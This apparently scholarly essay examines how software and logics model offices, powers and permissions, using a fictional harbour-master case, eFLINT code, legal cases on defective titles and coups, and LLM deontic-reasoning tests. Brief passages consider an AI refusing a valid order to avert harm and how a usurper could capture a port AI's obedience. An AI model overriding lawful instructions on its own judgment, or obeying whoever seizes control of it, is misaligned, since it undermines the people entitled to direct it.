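The strictest approach lets through only the messages that the rules allow. A designer draws an institution's rules in a graphical tool called ISLANDER, and a program called AMELI runs them. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) explain both tools using a double auction, a market in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit offers.

The market has two main scenes, which are structured conversations between people or programs in particular roles. In the meeting room, traders tell a trade manager what they want to buy or sell. When enough of them are interested in the same commodity, the manager opens a trading room, and each trader who enters it becomes a buyer or a seller. There is only one meeting room, but many trading rooms can be open at once. A separate diagram specifies how the scenes connect and which roles can move between them.

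Each scene is itself a diagram whose arrows connect the possible states of the conversation. Each arrow is labelled with either a time limit or a type of message, along with the roles of the message's sender and receiver. It can also have a constraint, for example that buyers may accept only the lowest offer. A message is valid if it matches an arrow leading out of the current state and meets the constraints. Participants never talk to each other directly. AMELI gives each of them a "governor", a small program that passes on valid messages and blocks the rest.

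ISLANDER also has rules that create obligations when someone has sent one message but not another. In the port, such a rule could require a harbour master who has ordered a closure without consulting the pilots to explain herself to the board. AMELI would let Alba's closure take effect on Monday and keep the obligation on its list until she explained. On Tuesday evening it would stop her message, because she would no longer be playing the role that can send it.

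Handing over the post could be difficult, however, because each scene has a minimum and a maximum number of participants for every role, and AMELI enforces both when people enter and leave. If both limits for harbour master are one, which seems the natural setting, Alba can't leave before Brun has entered, and Brun can't enter before Alba has left. The designers would have to let the scene run briefly with no harbour master or with two.

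### Organisations and their roles

MOISE+ is a model for describing whole organisations. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier use the example of a football team to explain its three parts in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*.

The structural specification lists the roles and the relations between them. A coach has authority over players, and therefore over attackers, since an attacker is a kind of player. Nobody may hold two roles unless the specification declares them compatible. A port could use this default to stop a board member from also being harbour master. The specification also sets how many people each role needs, but if a team lacks its goalkeeper, the only consequence is that the team is not "well formed", so a handover causes no deadlock.

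The functional specification breaks a goal into smaller ones. To score, the team gets the ball to midfield, moves it into the attack and shoots. The designer groups these smaller goals into missions, such as getting the ball on the left of midfield and passing it to the left attacker.

The deontic specification then connects roles to missions. It can oblige or permit the holder of a role to take on a mission, either at all times or only at certain times, such as Sunday afternoons. In the example, the goalkeeper is permitted to take on the mission at the top of the tree, so she may start the whole plan. Once she does, the other players must take on their own missions.

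In Hohfeld's terms, the goalkeeper has a power because her act gives other people duties. MOISE+ records this power as a permission, as Lindahl's definition did, and has the same difficulty with Alba's closure. Its authority relation also doesn't include limits, so the 72-hour limit would have to be recorded elsewhere. Hübner and colleagues leave open how members come to follow or break the organisation's norms.

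*Bridging Agent Theory and Object Orientation*, by Baldoni, Boella and van der Torre, describes powerJava, an extension of the programming language Java that comes closer to the logic of acting in a role. In powerJava, each role is defined inside the definition of an institution. To get Chris's enrolment number, a program has to address him as a student of a particular school. If he studies at two schools, it gets a different number for each. In the same way, a program could close the port on Brun's behalf only by addressing him as the port's harbour master, much as Carmo and Pacheco attach a role to each act.

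However, powerJava creates a new role object for each person who takes up the role. When Brun replaced Alba, the records of the hours Alba had used and the berth she had promised would disappear with her role object, unless the programmers had stored them in the port's object.

### Societies whose members break the rules

AMELI can stop a message, but it can't make a winning bidder pay for goods outside the system. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, by Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, starts from markets and negotiations whose members have conflicting goals and may fail or refuse to follow the norms. Its specifications distinguish what a member can physically do, what it has the institutional power to do and what it is permitted to do.

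Suppose a manager invites bids for a job and must wait until Friday to award the contract. If she sends the award on Thursday, it creates a contract, but she has broken a rule. If an assistant without authority sends the same message, it creates no contract, whatever the day.

Artikis and his co-authors write such rules in the event calculus, a logic of what events change. Under each rule, an event starts or ends a fact, and a fact that has started continues until another event ends it. To find out whether the port is closed on Wednesday, a program looks for an earlier order that closed it, checks that the sender had the power at that moment, and checks that nothing has ended the closure since. No rule makes a dismissal end a closure, so Alba's order stays in force. Rong and Ding's logic had no such account of why a duty persists. The specification is also executable, so designers can enter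 a sequence of events and see who has which powers, permissions and obligations after each one.

### Blocking a violation or answering it

Regimentation means making a forbidden act impossible in software. *A Formal Road from Institutional Norms to Organizational Structures* (Grossi, Dignum and Meyer, 2007) gives the example of a buyer who has won an auction and must pay by bank transfer or credit card. A designer can regiment this duty by building the system so that the buyer can do nothing at that point except pay in one of these two ways, which leaves the duty in the rules but makes it impossible to break.

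They distinguish this kind of control from the rules that give people powers, so two systems can have the same rules about who is entitled to do what but let people do different things.

The introduction to AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005) quotes an earlier complaint about regimentation. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa said that designers often just ruled out illegal behaviour, although it was very important to specify what should happen if it occurred.

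Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, give such a specification for a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. If nobody accepts within a set time, the auctioneer must announce a lower price within a few seconds. If he fails to, the system gains the authority to announce the price itself and to lower his reputation score, and he has to pay a fine. The violation is extinguished if he pays on time and becomes irrecoverable if he doesn't, whether or not anyone else punishes him.

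The people who impose penalties can break rules too, so they may need someone to penalize them, and so on without end. Fornara and Colombetti suggest that when punishment must be certain, the system itself should impose it, because the system can't decide not to.

Their norms apply to roles, but when an event activates a norm, the duty attaches to whoever holds the role at that moment. This is right for a fine, since Alba should still have to pay for her own breach after her dismissal, but wrong for the berth she promised for June, which Brun has to provide.

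In the port, regimentation suits void acts much better than forbidden ones. If the software stops Alba's message on Tuesday evening, it changes nobody's legal position, and it can keep a copy for the board. But if it refused her Monday closure until the pilots' log showed a consultation, it would take away a power that the port's rules give her. People could die as a result if the pilots' radio had failed and ships were heading for a new sandbank. The board may prefer the stricter arrangement, as the neighbouring port does, but it should adopt it by amending the rules, because otherwise a programmer has changed the office's powers. Recording a forbidden act is not always enough, and the designers may reasonably want the AI to refuse even a valid order if it would run a ship aground.

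### How eFLINT works

eFLINT, which researchers at the University of Amsterdam designed, is short for "executable FLINT". A specification consists of facts, acts, duties and events. Following Hohfeld, every duty has a holder and a claimant, to whom the holder owes it. An act has a list of effects, which can include creating or ending other people's duties.

*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* explains the language through an auction. David, the auctioneer, puts up a watch with a minimum price of 100. Raising a hand is a physical action, and a rule makes it trigger the institutional act of placing a bid. Alice, Bob, Alice, Chloe and Bob raise their hands in turn. When David ends the bidding, Bob acquires a duty to pay him. Each bid after the first adds 20 in the code, so Bob owes 180. (The explanation beside the code has 140,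 which would be right if each bid added 10.)

A condition on a physical action limits what people are able to do, while a condition on an institutional act limits what they are permitted to do. If someone performs an institutional act when its conditions are not met, the interpreter reports a violation, but the act still takes effect. Early versions required a special keyword for this behaviour, but the designers made it the default in the third version to separate power from permission. This gives the right result for both Alba's closure and the marriage performed by the disobedient priest.

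The same feature can produce wrong results when the rules describe an office. A drafter might naturally write "the sender is harbour master" as an ordinary condition of reopening the port. Alba's message on Tuesday would then wrongly reopen the port and wrongly count as a violation. To limit the power itself, the drafter has to use the keyword `When`, either on the effect or on the rule that turns a message into an official act.

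### How well tested is eFLINT?

The designers draw on 11 software systems that use the language.

| System | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| FLINT Rule Editor | Helps experts at a Dutch government IT organisation to write formal interpretations of laws |
| Medical Data | Turns privacy law and a medical consortium's agreement into rules on access to data |
| Normative Advisors | Gives software agents an adviser that reasons about norms |
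| Ex-post Enforcement | Decides how to respond to violations, in some cases with a human's help |
| eFLINT-check | Checks in advance whether a specification has certain properties |
| Case Management | Shows civil servants and citizens what they may and must do in a case |
| Normative Sources | Stores competing interpretations and links them to the legal text |
| AMdEX Fieldlab | Enforces agreements on data exchange while the system runs |
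| Brane Orchestrator | Plans data-processing tasks that comply with the rules |
| JustAct | Helps the parties to a data exchange to agree on policies and account for their decisions |
| eFLINT reasoner in DMI | Enforces privacy and governance rules on a Dutch platform for sharing data |

Most of these systems are laboratory tests of an idea or demonstrations to stakeholders in a realistic setting. Eight peer-reviewed papers, two theses and a white paper report the results. Only the last system is an operational service. It is part of a product released in October 2025, and the company Abykys maintains it. The evidence that eFLINT can express many kinds of rules is therefore much stronger than the evidence that organisations can depend on it from day to day.

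eFLINT has two main implementations. The designers wrote the reference interpreter to be easy to read and change, but it is slow. The newer eFLINT-clingo translates a specification for Clingo, an established solver for logic programs. On artificial tests, eFLINT-clingo was typically about twice as fast on the simplest inputs and up to 25 times as fast on long chains of inference, though it was slower at listing prime numbers. The designers also timed both on the data platform's 1,543 lines of rules. The most complex of four scenarios, with 49 statements, took 3.7 seconds on eFLINT-clingo and 19.5 on the reference interpreter. A much simpler scenario took 0.5 and 15.5 seconds, so eFLINT-clingo's advantage shrank from about 33 times to five as the scenarios became more complex.

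A few seconds is fast enough for closure orders. But eFLINT-clingo needs the whole scenario before it starts, so for now a port would have to rerun its history with each new message or write extra software to track the current state.

The new implementation, eFLINT-clingo, also corrects a fault in the reference interpreter that matters when an office is vacant. Suppose the port has two deputies and a rule that each acts as harbour master if the other doesn't. The reference interpreter would pick one of them, and users couldn't predict which. eFLINT-clingo returns both outcomes, which reveals that the rule is defective.

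*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* also lists limits that neither implementation overcomes. eFLINT has no clock. It cannot rank conflicting norms, so a drafter has to write the exception for a leaking tanker into the rule on consultation instead of adding a stronger rule that overrides it, as defeasible logic allows. Neither implementation can report which rules and events made a fact true, although a port board would often want to know. Lawyers without programming experience find the language hard to use.

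### The harbour case in code

The following pseudocode simplifies eFLINT's syntax. It counts time in hours from noon on the first Monday.

```
Var  harbour-master  Identified by person   // at most one at a time
Var  closed-until    Identified by hour
Var  now             Identified by hour     // from an outside clock
Bool consulted                              // from the pilots' log

// Messages that the system accepts
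Physical order-closure    Actor sender  Related to length
    Syncs with close(sender, length)     When harbour-master(sender)
Physical order-reopening  Actor sender
    Syncs with reopen(sender)            When harbour-master(sender)
Physical send-resolution  Actor sender  Related to person
    Syncs with appoint(sender, person)   When board(sender)

// Official acts
Act close    Actor sender  Related to length
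    Holds when harbour-master(sender)
    Conditioned by consulted
    Creates closed-until(now + smaller-of(length, 72))
    Terminates consulted
Act reopen   Actor sender
    Holds when harbour-master(sender)
    Terminates closed-until
Act appoint  Actor sender  Related to person
    Holds when board(sender)
    Creates harbour-master(person)

Duty stay-out  Holder captain  Claimant port-authority
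    Holds when now < closed-until
    Violated when entering(captain)
```

`Syncs with` makes a message trigger an official act, and the `When` after it limits the power to the right sender. `Conditioned by` states what the sender must do to avoid a breach. `Creates` and `Terminates` list the effects. The table adds times of day to the five events and shows the state after each.

| Event | Harbour master | Port closed until | Did the act take effect? | Violation |
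| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, noon (hour 0): Alba orders a closure of 72 hours without consulting the pilots | Alba | Hour 72, Thursday noon | Yes | Alba closed the port without consultation |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. (hour 22): the board appoints Brun in Alba's place | Brun | Hour 72 | Yes | None |
| Tuesday, 7 p.m. (hour 31): Alba orders the port reopened | Brun | Hour 72 | No | None |
| The next Tuesday, noon (hour 192): Brun, after consulting the pilots, orders a closure of 96 hours | Brun | Hour 264, Friday noon | For 72 of the 96 hours | None |
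| An hour later (hour 193): Brun declares that nobody can dismiss him | Brun | Hour 264 | No | None |

On Monday, Alba is harbour master, so her message triggers `close`. The pilots' log contains no consultation, so the interpreter reports a violation, with Alba's name and the act, but the port still closes. Every captain known to the system now has a duty to stay out, including one whose ship registers at two o'clock, because the duty comes from a rule that the interpreter reapplies in each new state. If `close` had instead created a separate duty for each captain known at noon, the captain who registered at two would have been free to sail in.

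When the board appoints Brun, Alba's tenure ends automatically, because a `Var` can have only one value. The closure she ordered remains in force, because the entry `closed-until(72)` doesn't mention her. If the rules instead treated the port as closed whenever "the harbour master has ordered a closure", the interpreter would look for an order from Brun on Tuesday, find none and reopen the port. Captains owe their duty to the port authority for a similar reason. In the auction, by contrast, Bob owes the money to David by name, and would still owe it to him if the auction house replaced David that evening.

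Alba's message on Tuesday evening is an ordinary physical action. She no longer meets the condition after `When`, so the message triggers nothing. It breaks no rule and stays in the log, where Brun can see it. Dong and Roy's logic could not represent such a harmless void act.

Brun's 96-hour order comes from the right person after a proper consultation, but it exceeds the 72-hour limit. What happens to the extra 24 hours depends on where the drafter puts that limit. In the pseudocode it is part of the effect, so the port closes for 72 hours. If the drafter adds "length is at most 72" to the `When` of `order-closure`, the whole order is void and the port stays open. If the drafter makes the limit a condition of permission and leaves it out of the effect, the port closes for all 96 hours and Brun has committed a violation. All three versions fit the port's rule that the harbour master "may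 close the port for up to 72 hours". The third is the worst for an office, because it turns a limit on Brun's power into a duty that he can break.

Brun's declaration about dismissal matches none of the messages the system accepts, so nothing changes, and the board can replace him the next morning. This result depends on the software around eFLINT, because the interpreter itself accepts new declarations along with ordinary statements, and a later declaration overrides an earlier one with the same name. The designers chose this so that people could update the rules while a system was running. If Brun's text reached the interpreter directly, he could send a new version of `appoint` that had no effect, or assert that he was harbour master after the board had replaced him. eFLINT has no module system for hiding parts of a specification from particular users. Until it has one, another program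 has to block such input, and any limits on amending the office's rules belong in that program too.

The clock is also outside the specification. If it stops on Wednesday, the port stays closed until somebody notices. Anyone who can set the clock forward can reopen the port.

### Choices that the port's rules leave open

The pseudocode runs without any warning that the port's rules are incomplete, but in writing it the drafter has answered several questions that only the board should decide.

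| Question | Answer in the pseudocode | Another possible answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a new order restart the 72 hours? | Yes, so an order every three days would keep the port closed for good | The office has 72 hours for each emergency, and Brun inherits what Alba has left |
| Does a shorter order replace a longer one? | Yes | The later end date prevails |
| How long does a consultation count? | Until the next closure, even if that is a year later | For a day |
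| Can Brun rely on a consultation that Alba held? | Yes | Each holder must consult |
| When does an appointment begin? | When the board's resolution reaches the system | When the board votes, or when the new holder accepts |
| Is it a breach to order more than 72 hours? | No | Yes, even though the extra hours have no effect |
| Is it a breach for a former harbour master to send an order? | No | Yes, if she claims still to hold the post |
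| Does a closure bind ships already in the port? | No, only ships that try to enter | They must leave, or must not move |
| Who can act while the post is vacant? | Nobody | A deputy |

As in defeasible logic, the drafter must choose how to treat a blank pilots' log. By default, eFLINT treats a fact as false if it can't establish it, so the system would report a violation that Alba may not have committed. The drafter can avoid this by declaring `consulted` an open type, whose value may be unknown. When the interpreter needs an unknown value, it stops and requests it as input. eFLINT-clingo doesn't support open types yet, so a port that used them would have to run the slow implementation.

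Stopping to ask is also risky here, because the interpreter would pause before the closure took effect, and ships could keep sailing towards a leaking tanker while somebody looked for the log. The answer affects only whether Alba broke a duty, and the port is closed either way. The drafter should remove the condition from `close` and have each closure create a duty for the harbour master to show the board a record of the consultation once the port is shut.

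## What if the holder's title is defective or disputed?

In the pseudocode, Brun is harbour master because the board's resolution reached the system. His title is therefore an institutional fact, like the closure of the port, and the counts-as rule behind it can go wrong. The board may have made a mistake when it appointed him, a rival body may claim to be the real board and appoint somebody else, or a man with armed followers may move into the harbour office.

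### Acts under a flawed appointment

Suppose the board appointed Brun at a meeting one member short of a quorum, and nobody notices for three months. By then he has closed the port twice, waived some mooring fees and promised several berths. If only a validly appointed harbour master has the power to do these things, none of his acts had legal effect. The captains who waited outside had no duty to wait, and the shipping lines still owe the fees.

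Courts in common-law countries avoid this result with the de facto officer doctrine, under which the acts of someone who appears to hold an office can bind the public even if the appointment later proves defective. A captain can't inspect the board's minutes before deciding whether to obey a closure, and government would be chaotic if people could reopen any past decision by finding a fault in an official's appointment.

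In Carmo and Pacheco's notation, the ordinary rule for closures makes title a condition:

D(a, order sent) ∧ qual(a:r) ⇒ₛ E(a:r, port closed)

The doctrine adds a second rule:

D(a, order sent) ∧ colour(a:r) ⇒ₛ E(a:r, port closed)

Here colour(a:r), from the lawyers' phrase "colour of title", means that a openly occupies the office r and has an appointment that looks regular, or at least a general reputation for holding the office. Neither rule implies that a really holds r. Brun's closures are valid, but anyone with standing to challenge his title directly can still do so. American courts have also traditionally refused to let such an officer claim his salary. With the second rule, the logic can't keep the principle that only someone who holds a role can act in it. Otherwise the AI will infer from Brun's valid closures that his appointment was good.

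The doctrine has three limits, and each adds a condition to the rule. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court held that there can be no de facto officer without an office. Commissioners in a Tennessee county had issued bonds, but the statute that created their posts was void, so the bonds were void too. Courts also generally hold that an office can't have a de facto holder while the rightful one is in possession. Alba's message on Tuesday evening therefore has no effect, even on captains who haven't heard about her dismissal. In *Coppard v. Customs and Excise* (2003), the English Court of Appeal upheld the decision of a judge who hadn't realised that he lacked authority to hear the case, but it would not have done so if he had known. On that view, colour(a:r) depends partly on what a knows, and registers don't record that.

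The most important limit for people subject to an office comes from the US Supreme Court's *Ryder v. United States* (1995). A court-martial had convicted Ryder, a member of the Coast Guard, and he appealed to a panel of three judges. He objected that two of them had been appointed in violation of the US Constitution's Appointments Clause, which determines who may appoint federal officers. A higher military court agreed with him about the appointments but upheld his conviction because it considered the judges' acts valid de facto. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Ryder had a right to a new hearing before a properly appointed panel because he had objected before the judges ruled on his case. Without that right, people would have little reason to raise such objections.

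In defeasible logic, a timely objection would be a stronger rule that defeats the de facto rule for the person who objects. This works well for a conviction, which mainly concerns one person. A port closure would be much less useful if it bound every captain except one who had read the board's minutes and objected. The port could reasonably keep the order in force for everyone while the board or a court dealt with the objection.

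American lawyers still disagree about how far the doctrine extends. Judge Aileen Cannon, who in 2024 dismissed an indictment of Donald Trump because of a flaw in the special counsel's appointment, has relied on an absolute rule that invalidates everything an improperly appointed federal officer does. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, objects that she disregarded *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the past acts of a wrongly appointed commission stand. Under the absolute rule, the port's AI would have to undo three months of orders once someone discovered that too few members had attended the meeting.

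The reputation condition is risky for an AI that runs a port. If the AI accepts a forged appointment and turns ships away on an impostor's orders, captains will take him for the harbour master, and he gains the reputation that the rule requires. The AI's own obedience should therefore not count towards colour(a:r). It would be safer to require an actual decision by the board, even a faulty one.

### Two boards for one central bank

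The de facto rule assumes that only one person is acting as the officeholder. In 2019 two groups claimed to act for the Central Bank of Venezuela, which had about $1.95 billion of gold at the Bank of England. Nicolás Maduro had appointed the central bank's president in 2018. In January 2019 the National Assembly, Venezuela's legislature, declared that Maduro had usurped the country's presidency and that the Assembly's leader, Juan Guaidó, was interim president. That July, Guaidó appointed a rival board for the central bank. A week later the Supreme Tribunal, Venezuela's highest court, declared the appointment void.

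The Bank of England received conflicting instructions, and so did Deutsche Bank, which owed the central bank about $120 million under a gold swap. Neither tried to work out which claimant was genuine. Deutsche Bank asked an English court to appoint receivers to hold the money, and the Bank of England asked the court whose instructions it should follow.

The case reached the UK Supreme Court, where Lloyd-Jones (2021), in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”*, gave a judgment with which the other four judges agreed. His reasoning has three main steps:

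1. The British government had recognised Guaidó as interim president since 4 February 2019. Courts must treat such a statement as conclusive, because the executive and the judiciary must speak with "one voice" about who leads a foreign state.
2. English courts don't question whether an official act that a foreign government performs on its own territory is valid under that country's law. They therefore had to accept Guaidó's appointments.
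3. There is an exception if the foreign country's own courts have annulled the act, since an English court that follows them isn't passing judgment on the act itself. But it can't follow a ruling whose reasoning depends on the view that Guaidó was not president.

The Supreme Court sent the case back for a decision on the Venezuelan rulings. Cockerill (2022), in *In the Matter of Section 44 of the Arbitration Act 1996*, refused to recognise them. She found that they depended on that view and that the proceedings behind them had seriously breached natural justice, but she did not find cogent evidence that the Supreme Tribunal was corrupt or lacked independence.

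Jones and Sergot's operator can represent the disagreement. Let e be English law and v be Venezuelan law as the Supreme Tribunal interprets it:

- Rₑ qual(Guaidó Board : board of the central bank)
- Rᵥ qual(Maduro Board : board of the central bank)

Even if we add that the bank can have only one board, these formulas don't contradict each other, because axiom D applies only within a single institution. A custodian with the rule "obey the board of the central bank" still has to choose between e and v. The Bank of England uses e because it is subject to English courts. A custodian of gold in a vault in Caracas would presumably have had to use v. The logic provides no reason to prefer either index.

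Requiring the custodian to follow Venezuelan law wouldn't settle the matter. English courts treated Guaidó's decrees appointing the board as valid acts of the Venezuelan state, while the tribunal in Caracas treated them as void. So what Venezuelan law provides according to English law (RₑRᵥA) can differ from what Venezuelan law provides (RᵥA). The National Assembly also disagreed with the tribunal about what the Venezuelan constitution required, and disputed the appointment of some of the tribunal's judges. An AI instructed to follow "the law of the country" would have had to choose sides in that dispute.

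The Court of Appeal had earlier tried to separate two facts that qual(a:r) combines. It thought the government might recognise Guaidó as the person entitled to be president and Maduro as the person who exercised the powers. The Maduro Board argued that in such a case recognition of the person exercising the powers prevails. Lloyd-Jones rejected the Court of Appeal's reading of the government's statement and doubted that the distinction was still useful in English courts, partly because "de facto government" has so many meanings. I think the distinction is still useful in an AI's records, because separate entries for who is entitled to an office and who controls it would at least prevent the AI from inferring one from the other.

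The index also needs a date. The Venezuelan opposition disbanded Guaidó's interim government, and Britain stopped recognising him on 5 January 2023. The Maduro Board argued that his appointments had therefore lost their protection. According to Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency*, the Court of Appeal disagreed, because the British government had withdrawn recognition only for the future. His earlier acts kept their status, much as Alba's closure remained in effect after her dismissal.

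The British government then recognised neither man, and the Court of Appeal sent the case back again. Lloyd-Jones explained that where the government has made no express statement, courts must find out for themselves who actually carries out the functions of government. English law can therefore decide who holds the same office by either a letter from a ministry or evidence from the country concerned.

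US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. City AM's *Bank of England Venezuelan gold in focus after Maduro capture* reported that the British foreign secretary planned to keep withholding recognition, though she also said the Bank of England makes its own decisions. Britain announced in September that it would upgrade relations to ambassador level, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Britain to appoint ambassador to Venezuela*. That alone doesn't amount to recognition in an English court, because Lloyd-Jones held that judges may not infer recognition from diplomatic dealings.

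The gold was still in London in late November 2026. *Alto funcionario británico vendrá por asunto del oro* (Rojas, 2026) reported that a senior British official would come to Caracas to discuss it and that a court decision still denied Venezuela access to it. *Venezuela Says UK Envoy to Visit on Gold* (The Rio Times, 2026) pointed out that only Venezuela's ruling party had announced the visit.

The two sides may eventually make the choice of index unnecessary. El Comercio's *Venezuela celebra la mejora de relaciones con Reino Unido* reports that in August the government and part of the opposition agreed to recover the reserves for the victims of two earthquakes in June. They plan to send a commission to London with three members from the government and three representing former deputies of the Assembly elected in 2015. If every plausible holder of an office gives the same instruction, a custodian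 can follow it without deciding who holds the office. But the custodian must still decide who counts as plausible, which is difficult here because the opposition leaders María Corina Machado and Edmundo González are not part of the agreement.

The custodians' approach of freezing the assets and asking a court is a sensible model for an AI that holds money or data, but it can be slow. The Maduro Board asked for an urgent hearing in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic, and more than six years later the gold hadn't moved. The approach also doesn't work for a port, which has to be open or closed while the court decides. If two people claim to be harbour master, the AI needs a default, such as keeping the last undisputed order in force until it expires and allowing only emergency closures after that.

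### Courts after a coup

English judges could rely on their own government to identify Venezuela's president. Judges in a country where someone has just seized power have no such outside authority, and they may hold their posts under the constitution that the new ruler has abolished.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued that each legal rule gets its validity from a higher one, and that the chain ends in a "basic norm", which lawyers presuppose when they treat the constitution as binding. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), he discusses a group that tries to overthrow a monarchy by force. If people generally come to obey the new government, lawyers presuppose a new basic norm, and the group's acts count as making law. If the attempt fails, the same acts count as treason under the old constitution.

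The Supreme Court of Pakistan applied this theory in *State v. Dosso* (1958). On 7 October 1958 President Iskander Mirza abolished the constitution and imposed martial law. The court was reviewing a lower court's finding that convictions by councils of elders violated the constitution's guarantee of equality. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir cited Kelsen and held that a successful revolution is itself a lawful way of changing a constitution. The guarantee therefore no longer existed, and the convictions stood. The court gave its judgment within three weeks of the coup, on the same day that Mirza's army chief, Ayub Khan, forced him out.

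The Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for several British territories, reached the opposite result in *Madzimbamuto v. Lardner-Burke* (decided in 1968, reported in 1969). In 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, had declared independence without Britain's consent. It detained Daniel Madzimbamuto, a black nationalist, under its own emergency regulations. The local courts upheld the detention because the regime was in control, but the Privy Council held that the detention was unlawful. Lord Reid distinguished *Dosso* because nobody in Pakistan had still been contesting the new regime, while Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia.

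The regime ignored the ruling. Two Rhodesian judges resigned that year, and the remaining judges accepted the regime as the lawful government. An AI that used Lord Reid's test would have to judge whether the old government was still making a serious attempt to return. A usurper would have a strong reason to convince the AI that the old government wasn't.

Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab* (1972), where Asma Jilani challenged her father's detention under martial law. The court held that General Yahya Khan, who took power in 1969, had been a usurper. It also held that Munir had misused Kelsen by treating a theory of how lawyers understand a revolution as a rule that required judges to uphold one. The court was much safer than Munir had been, because Yahya Khan had already lost power. After another general's coup in 1977, it upheld the new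 regime on the ground of necessity while that general was still in charge.

Hart's rule of recognition comes closer than Kelsen's basic norm to something an AI could check, because it is a practice among officials rather than a presupposition. But it has the same difficulty after a coup. In Rhodesia, officials in London and officials in Salisbury, the colony's capital, followed different rules. An observer could report that disagreement, but a judge in Salisbury had to choose which rules to follow, and her decision would become part of the practice she was trying to identify. Hart noticed something similar when courts settle basic constitutional questions that nobody had foreseen. He wrote that in such cases "all that succeeds is success", meaning that the courts gain the authority to decide these questions only if people later accept the decision.

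Judges have sometimes favoured upholding some of a usurper's acts and not others, depending on their content. Lord Pearce, who dissented in *Madzimbamuto*, would have upheld acts that served the ordinary running of the state, respected citizens' rights under the lawful constitution and did not help the usurpation. The court in *Asma Jilani* used similar conditions to save many of Yahya Khan's acts. Like the de facto officer doctrine, these conditions protect people who married or bought land under the regime, without giving the ruler a title. An AI in an occupied port could apply them by continuing to guide ships safely past each other while refusing to delete the board's register. Some orders would be harder to classify, such as a closure "for fog" that might really be meant to keep out the ship carrying the lawful harbour master.

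### Can members' acceptance settle who holds the office?

Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin, Benoit Gaudou and Andreas Herzig proposed a logic in *The Logic of Acceptance* (2009) that bases institutional facts on the attitudes of an institution's members, much as Hart based law on the practice of officials. Its main operator can be written as follows:

Acc(C:x, A)

This means that the people in group C accept A while they function together as members of institution x. Acceptance differs from belief. A pilot may think privately that Brun's appointment was a mistake and still accept him as harbour master at work. A fact holds in the institution if every group accepts it in this way:

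[x]A if and only if Acc(C:x, A) for every group C

Lorini and his co-authors derive what an institution recognises from people's attitudes, whereas Jones and Sergot take it as given. In Lorini's account, counts-as rules are conditionals that people accept in their role as members of the institution.

Suppose Drago, who commands a militia, occupies the harbour office and declares himself harbour master. At first, all the port authority's members still accept Brun, so Brun is harbour master according to x. After two weeks, everyone except one pilot has accepted Drago, many of them out of fear. No candidate now has everyone's acceptance, so neither man is harbour master according to x, and an AI using the logic would treat the office as vacant.

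Drago then drives the pilot out of the port authority. In this logic, a group that isn't functioning as part of an institution counts as accepting everything, and so is ignored. The pilot no longer blocks anything and everyone who remains accepts Drago, so [x]qual(Drago : harbour master) is true. The coup is valid in this logic, but only once it has succeeded completely. The Rhodesian judges' resignations had a similar effect, because the judges who remained accepted the regime.

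In related work, Lorini and Longin let members give a smaller group of "legislators" the authority to settle institutional facts. This would fit the port better, since one stubborn pilot could no longer make the office vacant. It would also make Drago's task easier, because he would only need to win over the board.

Drago's title could still be defective even if the members also accept a rule that only the board can appoint a harbour master. By axiom K, if they accept that rule and accept Drago as harbour master, they must also accept that the board appointed him. That gives Drago a reason to obtain a resolution at gunpoint or forge one, and the members may accept that too. The logic describes which facts hold in an institution given its members' attitudes, however they came to have them. The AI could add a condition that the board voted freely, but it would then need evidence about coercion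 that a register of resolutions doesn't contain.

Any test based on acceptance or control becomes circular if it counts the AI's own obedience. An AI that assigns every ship its slot largely determines who controls the port. If the AI obeys whoever everyone else obeys, and everyone else obeys whoever commands the AI, Drago only needs to gain the AI's obedience first. The AI's designers should therefore exclude it from the group whose acceptance counts, and name in advance the register and the court that settle disputes about the office.

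This would make the AI harder to capture, but the AI would also stay loyal to that register and that court after the people of the port had replaced them for good reasons, as Brazilians replaced the constitution of 1969. So somebody must be able to change the index, and that power needs stricter limits than the harbour master's, because whoever holds it can choose the harbour master the AI obeys.

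## How well can language models reason about offices and powers?

In the pseudocode for the port, a programmer had already turned the board's rules into code, and every message arrived as an `order-closure` or a `send-resolution`. But real boards write their rules in prose, and Brun writes emails. An AI that runs a port would probably read both with a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Language models make mistakes that no choice of logic can prevent.

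### Duties and permissions in single sentences

The simplest experiments give a model one or two sentences and ask whether another follows. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 640 problems about obligation and permission and 480 syllogisms about duties. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, solving 84% of the problems and 78% of the syllogisms without help. After seeing one worked example of each pattern, it solved 97% and 92%.

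Without examples, GPT-4o accepted axiom D, by which whatever is obligatory is also permitted, in only 34 of 60 problems. Yet it solved all 60 problems of the form "it is not permitted, so it is not obligatory", which is logically equivalent. Ozeki and colleagues trace many of the failures to wording. Some problems express permission as "you can choose to", and GPT-4o denied that people who must look after their health can choose to do so. Most people would probably agree with GPT-4o, since being able to choose something normally includes the option not to do it.

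Another pattern comes from Alf Ross. In standard deontic logic, "you must pay your taxes" implies "you must pay your taxes or evade them". Ozeki and colleagues mark this inference as wrong because people reject it. GPT-4o accepted it in 24 of 40 problems when given no worked examples, and in none when given a few. The score therefore depends partly on which logic the researchers treat as correct, and a few examples can change which logic the model follows.

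GPT-4o also did worse on obligation and permission when the sentences contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". It scored 72% on these and 94% on sentences that agreed with common sense. This could matter for an office with unusual rules. Consultation works differently at Alba's port and the neighbouring one, so a model that expects it to work the same way everywhere will be wrong about one of them.

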